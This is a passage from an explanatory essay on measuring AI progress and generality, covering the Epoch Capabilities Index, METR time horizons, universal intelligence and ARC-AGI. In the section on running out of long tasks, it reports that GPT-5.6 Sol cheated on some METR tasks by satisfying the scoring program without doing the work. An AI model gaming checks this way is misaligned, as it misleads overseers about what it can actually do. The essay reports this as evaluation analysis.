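| One competing or earlier model | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Another | 67.7% | 21.3% |
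| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

If a single ability determined scores on both tests, the change in ln(score/(1 − score)) between two models would be the benchmark's slope times their difference in ability. The ratio of the changes on the two tests would then be the same for every pair of models. Between the first two rows, the change is 0.45 on the exam and 0.03 on remote work, so the ratio of remote work to the exam is 0.07. Between the last two, the changes are 0.32 and 0.96, and the ratio is 3. Chance may explain some of this, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting on remote work, but the difference is large.

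Zhu does not conclude how many abilities there are. Because different models were tested on different benchmarks, he found too few shared results to check whether a second ability could account for the errors the first left unexplained. The rankings on his ten linking benchmarks mostly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.809. The weakest agreement was between GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and older tests of knowledge.

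Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for different fields. To calculate them, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities, using the benchmarks in one field. Epoch AI warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that these scores can't show long-term trends in a field, so they can't yet be used to tell whether programming, say, has improved faster than mathematics.

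A single number seems a fair way to compare language models that companies trained in similar ways, because the general component is large. It is much less suitable for a machine that does only one thing.

### Are the distances real?

Epoch AI says a rise on the index from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the scale's zero point has no meaning, so GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.

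The claim of equal steps depends on the choice of curve. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 73% in one year and to 88% in the next. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, it gained one unit each year. If scores instead rise in a straight line with ability, the second year's gain was about two thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well as the logistic curves. The scores alone therefore give little reason to prefer one spacing over the other, although overlaps between easy and hard tests restrict the choice more than this example suggests.

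The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. Statisticians also choose the scale for IQ, and going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Elo ratings have a clearer meaning because each gap between two players' ratings corresponds to a chance of winning, but they don't measure how much more chess one player knows than the other.

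Zhu's results support the same conclusion. His scale used a method similar to Epoch AI's and many of the same scores, and the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.930 across 504 models. But leaving out the six suspect benchmarks changed the distances between models on his scale, while their order stayed almost identical. The date and size of the 2024 speed-up depend on distances, so they are less secure than the finding that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.

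### Old models, new data and the choice of tests

Epoch AI estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so a new result can change a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. The changes are usually small. In the main analysis by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 and GPT-4 had 1.60. Adding results from before 2023 changed these to 2.61 and 1.62. Epoch AI has since replaced its original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. It may also change the two models that fix the scale. Comparisons over time should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

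Small leads are also uncertain. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The intervals for o1 and o3 are each about three points wide, so a one-point lead between two models could easily result from which tests they were given.

Older models are harder to place because they have results on fewer benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the typical uncertainty was about twice as large for models from 2024 as for those from 2026, and twice as large for the weakest fifth of models as for the strongest fifth. He had expected more uncertainty for the strongest models, since they score near the top of many tests, but developers and independent testers run frontier models on many more benchmarks than other models.

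This matters most for the years before 2023. In the longer analysis by Ho and colleagues, a version of GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units higher, and GPT-5 scores about 1.0 unit above GPT-4. Many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggest that the later step was less noticeable because many good models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that their estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable. Adding the older data lowered the average rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

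New benchmarks cause a similar problem at the other end of the scale. With a slope of 1, a model 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7%, and a model 7 units below it 0.1%. On a test with 50 questions, both will probably solve none, so the results can't show how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

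The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The researchers repeated their calculation 100 times, leaving out some of the benchmarks at random, and 95% of the estimated rates of progress fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark. The researchers think the collection as a whole leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and none of its 38 benchmarks tests chess. Leaving out benchmarks at random can't correct a bias that runs through the whole collection.

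Because the method uses average scores, its results also depend on arbitrary decisions by test makers. If someone split MMLU into two equally difficult benchmarks, the same questions would count about twice as much.

Companies might also tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that large AI companies had reported in their own publications with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models did 0.12 units better on the first group, equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap is weak evidence of tuning. The comparison could also miss tuning, because training for one kind of test may raise scores on similar tests that nobody advertises.

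### An index that changes with its tests

For its Intelligence Index, the company Artificial Analysis runs each model on a set of tests in areas such as office work, programming and science, and averages the results. The average is easy to understand, and comparisons within one version of the index don't depend on assumptions about curves or slopes. But every model has to take every test, and the scale changes when the company replaces tests that have become too easy.

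Three models show how much. On version 4.1.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1. In September 2026, after the company had moved to version 4.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the two level and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, although neither model had changed. Some of the difference may come from the settings at which testers ran the models. Still, these figures don't provide a simple conversion between the versions, because this gap widened while another gap, of 4.5 points, closed. The company's current page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a different score, 57.

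Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on this index in November 2026, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1. The newer model beats its predecessor by more than 8 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and scores more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, so comparing the two index scores directly would wrongly suggest that it is slightly worse.

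## Does the length of tasks that AI completes measure progress?

The length of tasks that AI models can complete is a useful measure of progress in software work since 2019, though it has become very imprecise for the best models. It isn't meaningful for Deep Blue or Watson, because each did only one kind of task.

A ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no obvious practical meaning. METR, a non-profit research organisation, instead measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

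### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick which of four file names was a shell script (a file of commands). A nine-minute task was to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

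The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours. They estimated the times of 21 tasks themselves.

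Each model attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run commands, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch index, but task difficulty is based on how long people took rather than on the models' results.

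Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example. On the original tasks it had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the slope. At 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, so

β = 1.386 / ln(289 min / 27 min) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

For a task that takes a person 8 hours, or 480 minutes, the chance of success is therefore

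1 / (1 + e^(−0.585 × ln(289/480))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.297) = 43%

The same curve gives the chance for other lengths:

| Human time | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 71% | 43% | 22% |

Doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would complete more than a fifth of the tasks that take a person a full working week, but fail about one in eight of those that take ten minutes. Someone who needs dependable work would care more about the failures on short tasks. If the curve is taken literally, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

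*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler explanation, in which an agent faces the same risk of failure in each minute of human work a task contains. The chance of success would then be 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, far more than the actual 27. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which also suggests that a constant risk is too simple. One likely reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model.

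### What a horizon does and doesn't mean

A model may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

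Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Repeating a failed attempt is therefore often useless, but a user who knows which tasks suit the model can get a success rate well above 50%.

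A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Similarly, the agents that translated Bun don't have a horizon of three working years, because 64 copies of the model could divide much of the work by file.

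### From two seconds to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. This version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 157 general software and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering tasks and 66 tasks that take less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
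|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
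| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, the rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 from METR's January table, and the figures for GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data too closely, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at about 4.3 hours instead of 5.3.

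How fast the horizon has grown depends on which models and tasks one includes. METR gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the enlarged set uses old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR could not easily retest. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Most later estimates fall between these, with a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

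The models were largely the same in both columns, so much of the difference comes from the tasks. On the enlarged set, the estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together. But the results from the enlarged set show that changing the tasks can change the trend too.

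Equal increases in the time horizon don't always reflect equal improvement either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the models' results and compared it with how long the task takes people. Difficulty generally rose with time, but tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the lower end of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth in the following two years probably looks more impressive than it was.

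The two statisticians also calculated a general ability score for each model without assuming a fixed relation between time and difficulty. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons, and did so more closely than the horizons from the statisticians' improved method. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability in software even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

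### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

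Near this ceiling, a few disputed results can change the estimate greatly. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. METR did not consider the figures robust.

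In November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Longer tasks extend the range of ability that can be measured, but it is harder to time people on them. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

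METR has also tried measuring progress in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 worth of working time for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. This method gives credit for partial improvements and isn't limited by the longest task in a test set, but METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

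### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and abilities in other fields may differ greatly. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes people was a poor guide to a model's success at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model is almost as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% has little practical meaning.

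In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic even as software work, because a program has to be able to score each one, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. This is a good reply for moderately messy tasks, but it doesn't cover work that no program can score, which the test left out. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

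METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning also relies on automatic checks, so progress may be faster on automatically scored tasks than on tasks that require judgement.

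The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success fitted the contractors' times better. Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours might therefore correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour for someone who already knows the program. METR recommends interpreting the horizon as the time needed by a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge.

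Witkin also calls METR's human sample small and biased. METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used experts' estimates instead. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, all horizons would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. An error in only the long tasks would change the doubling time. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 151 days. If METR's times for the long tasks were twice the true ones, there would have been 5.5 doublings, or one every 179 days.

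Kwa and colleagues came across this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They attributed the difference partly to the benchmark's time estimates, which were too low for the easiest tasks and so made weaker models look worse.

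Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold because reliability is the main weakness of these systems and 50% success is a low standard. METR's best reply is that 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days in the original study compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. People also failed often in that study, succeeding in only 286 of 558 timed attempts (51%) at the longer tasks, though that doesn't excuse a model that fails short ones. Individual models can also depart from the trend. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

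Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat these ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve to each column, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, though the horizons are much shorter than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly changed, rising from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to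 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's results to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from whose times are used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the difference METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Messier tasks could easily account for the rest. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but OpenAI's own figures still show substantial progress at the 50% level.

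### Deep Blue and Watson

METR's series begins with GPT-2 because that model could attempt some of the same tasks as its successors. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition shows why the measure doesn't work for older machines. They define a model's success curve as its average chance of success on tasks that take humans a given amount of time, and they assume that the curve always falls as tasks get longer.

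Deep Blue would fail every METR task, including the three-second ones, so its success curve would stay at zero and never cross 50%. We could call this a horizon of zero, but that wouldn't distinguish Deep Blue from a pocket calculator. Watson might have answered some of the one-minute tasks that ask for simple facts from Wikipedia while failing three-second questions about file names. Its success rate would then rise with task length before dropping to zero, so the definition of a horizon wouldn't apply to it either.

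Using only chess tasks doesn't solve the problem, because Deep Blue's horizon then depends on whether the task is a move or a game. A person spends about three minutes on a move at tournament speed, and a game lasts hours. If a move is the task, Deep Blue's horizon might be a few minutes, like GPT-4's. But METR's definition might allow a whole game as a single task, because each move depends on the opponent's reply and several people couldn't divide up the work. Deep Blue took 58% of the points against the world champion, which would then give it a horizon of several hours, as long as that of Claude Opus 4.5.

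A horizon also requires tasks of different lengths. Suppose a person needs five seconds for a *Jeopardy!* clue. Watson's best answer was right on 75.4% of clues in its match, and ln(0.754/0.246) is 1.12, so METR's formula gives

h = 5 seconds × e^(1.12/β)

Watson's horizon is 15 seconds if the slope is 1, and three and a half minutes, the same as GPT-4's, if the slope is 0.3. More clues would not show which is right, because the slope can't be estimated from clues that are all the same length.

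Someone could test Deep Blue on chess problems that take people anywhere from a second to several hours, but its success rate would not necessarily fall as the problems took people longer. It might find a long forced checkmate in seconds that a grandmaster would need an hour to work out, yet misjudge a blocked position that the grandmaster understood at a glance. Even if its success rate did fall steadily, the result would be a time horizon for chess, with no link to METR's time horizons for software.

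METR's trend also can't be extended backwards. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in 2019, so with a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon in May 1997 would have been about five trillionths of a second.

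## How is generality measured?

There is no agreed way to measure generality. The main proposals average a system's results over many environments, measure how quickly it learns something new, or compare it with people on a range of abilities. Deep Blue has little or no generality by any of these measures. Results are less consistent for current models, whose abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has solved open mathematical problems but would usually lose a chess game to a good club player.

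### The argument over chess

In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, the historian Thomas Haigh said that mathematicians and programmers of the 1950s saw chess as a test of intelligence partly because they tended to be good at it. By the 1970s, he said, it was clear that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. Doubts about chess as a test were therefore at least 20 years old when Deep Blue won.

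People still disagreed about what the match had shown. IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Whether it did depends on the definition, since tree search, which Deep Blue used, is one of the field's oldest methods. The AAAI, a society of AI researchers, held a workshop on the match in 1997, and the papers listed in its *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Does Deep Blue use AI?", "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

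In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* that year, John McCarthy credited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod with comparing chess to the fruit fly. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and the results often apply to other animals. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred the flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies but little science. He thought the programs substituted computation for understanding, and that better ideas would let a program play as well with much less search. AlphaZero partly confirmed this 20 years later, when it beat Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions.

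AI researchers have often complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Haigh did this when he said Watson's win showed that being a quiz champion also has nothing to do with intelligence as most people think of it. If this happened with every task, no machine could ever count as intelligent.

Dropping chess as a test was reasonable, however, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could master it without being able to do anything else. A better test must be one that a machine built only for that test can't pass.

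### An average over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to solve the problem by including every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. They described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a system π the score

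Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the average total reward the system earns there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose the shortest program for the rules of chess and an opponent takes 2,000 bits. Perfect play would then add 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰², to Deep Blue's score. A simple program that learns by trial and error which of two buttons gives more reward might do so in an environment of only 20 bits, which has a weight of about one in a million. Learning to press the right button would therefore add far more to a system's score than beating Kasparov. Watson would gain almost as little from *Jeopardy!*. A language model would score much higher than either because it can pick up the rules of many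 simple games from its input.

Nobody can calculate the exact score for any of them. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method can find the shortest program for an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for so long that one can't tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, called the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that one can keep getting closer to it without ever knowing how close. Their practical version generated random programs as environments, ran learning programs in them and averaged the rewards.

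Any such test also depends on the programming language used to measure length. A task that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 2,000 in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, can get a very low score.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the reason for favouring simple ones. Legg and Hutter had appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. One can reply that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and that simplicity is less arbitrary than a list of someone's favourite tasks. But a hospital is a complex environment, and most people would consider a machine that could run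 a hospital more intelligent than one that excelled only at short patterns. The formula is more useful as a definition of generality than as a way to compare real systems. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the recent report by Genewein and colleagues, which still treats this theoretical ideal as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

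intelligence ≈ average of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Deep Blue was very skilled at chess, but people had built in nearly all its knowledge and it learned nothing during play. Watson learned from past clues how to weight its evidence, but it needed thousands of clues and weeks of engineering for each new kind of question. Chollet's full formula for intelligence can't be calculated exactly because it relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs. He therefore made a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which requires only basic knowledge about objects, counting and simple geometry.

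Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is a very small example, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test

. 2 .      . . .       3 . .      . . .       . 4 4
. . .  →   . . .       . . 3  →   . . .       . . .  →  ?
. . .      . 2 .       . . .      3 . 3       4 . .
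```

From the first example alone, the rule could be to turn the picture upside down. The second example rules this out, because turning it upside down would leave the 3 in the middle row where it is. The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer is a bottom row of three 4s. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks doesn't help much with new ones.

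### Three versions of ARC-AGI

For several years, results on ARC-AGI-1 suggested that scale alone would not produce this kind of learning. The best entry in a 2020 contest scored 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that by early 2024 basic language models had been scaled up more than 10,000-fold, but the best score had risen only to about 34%. A specialised system reached 55.5% in the 2024 contest.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising and important jump from GPT-3's 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o's 5% in 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, but not on the tasks used for the score.

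The first success was also expensive. According to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), o3 scored 75% at a cost of $200 per task, and Gemini 3 Pro matched that score eleven months later for $0.49 per task, a 400-fold fall. Chollet's definition does not count money, but it suggests that a system that needs enormous resources for an easy puzzle is solving it inefficiently.

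ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder version in March 2025. Its average task takes a person about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while reasoning models scored single-digit percentages and ordinary language models scored 0%, according to ARC Prize (2025). eWeek lists scores of 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

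These scores also rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computation, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of that year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single task using feedback. When ARC Prize published its analysis of the results, the best commercial model it had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

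ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the single puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Frontier models scored below 1% at the launch, and by July the best had reached about 30%. Then, on 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra:

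| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here, since Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

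OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' objection to the higher Astra score, which is that rival developers can't use the adapter's proprietary features.

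The adapter is the fairer setting for comparing Astra with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

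With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. The roughly 500 human players were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra kept track of objects and rules in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote new software for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving guards.

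By Chollet's standard, that is impressive learning, but the number of actions measures only the experience gained within a game. It leaves out Astra's training, which covered far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also bring years of experience to a new game, along with whatever evolution has built into the brain, and nobody has a good way to compare this background with Astra's training. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that Astra learns new games efficiently, but not that it acquired this ability efficiently.

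A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is not enough to show generality, because a system that can do nothing except ARC puzzles can achieve one. Deep Blue raised the same problem by winning at chess without being able to do anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that the company trained only on ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, much the same score as o3's on a different set. It got only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the newer version is harder to pass with a specialised design.

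ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that the real world lacks. Because it said this in advance, ARC Prize avoids the charge of changing the standard after a machine has met it. The limitation also means that the test can only show that a model lacks generality.

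### A profile based on human abilities

A broader test could check a system against everything an educated person can do. Dan Hendrycks and more than 20 colleagues tried this in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from many decades of human test results. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the total:

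| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
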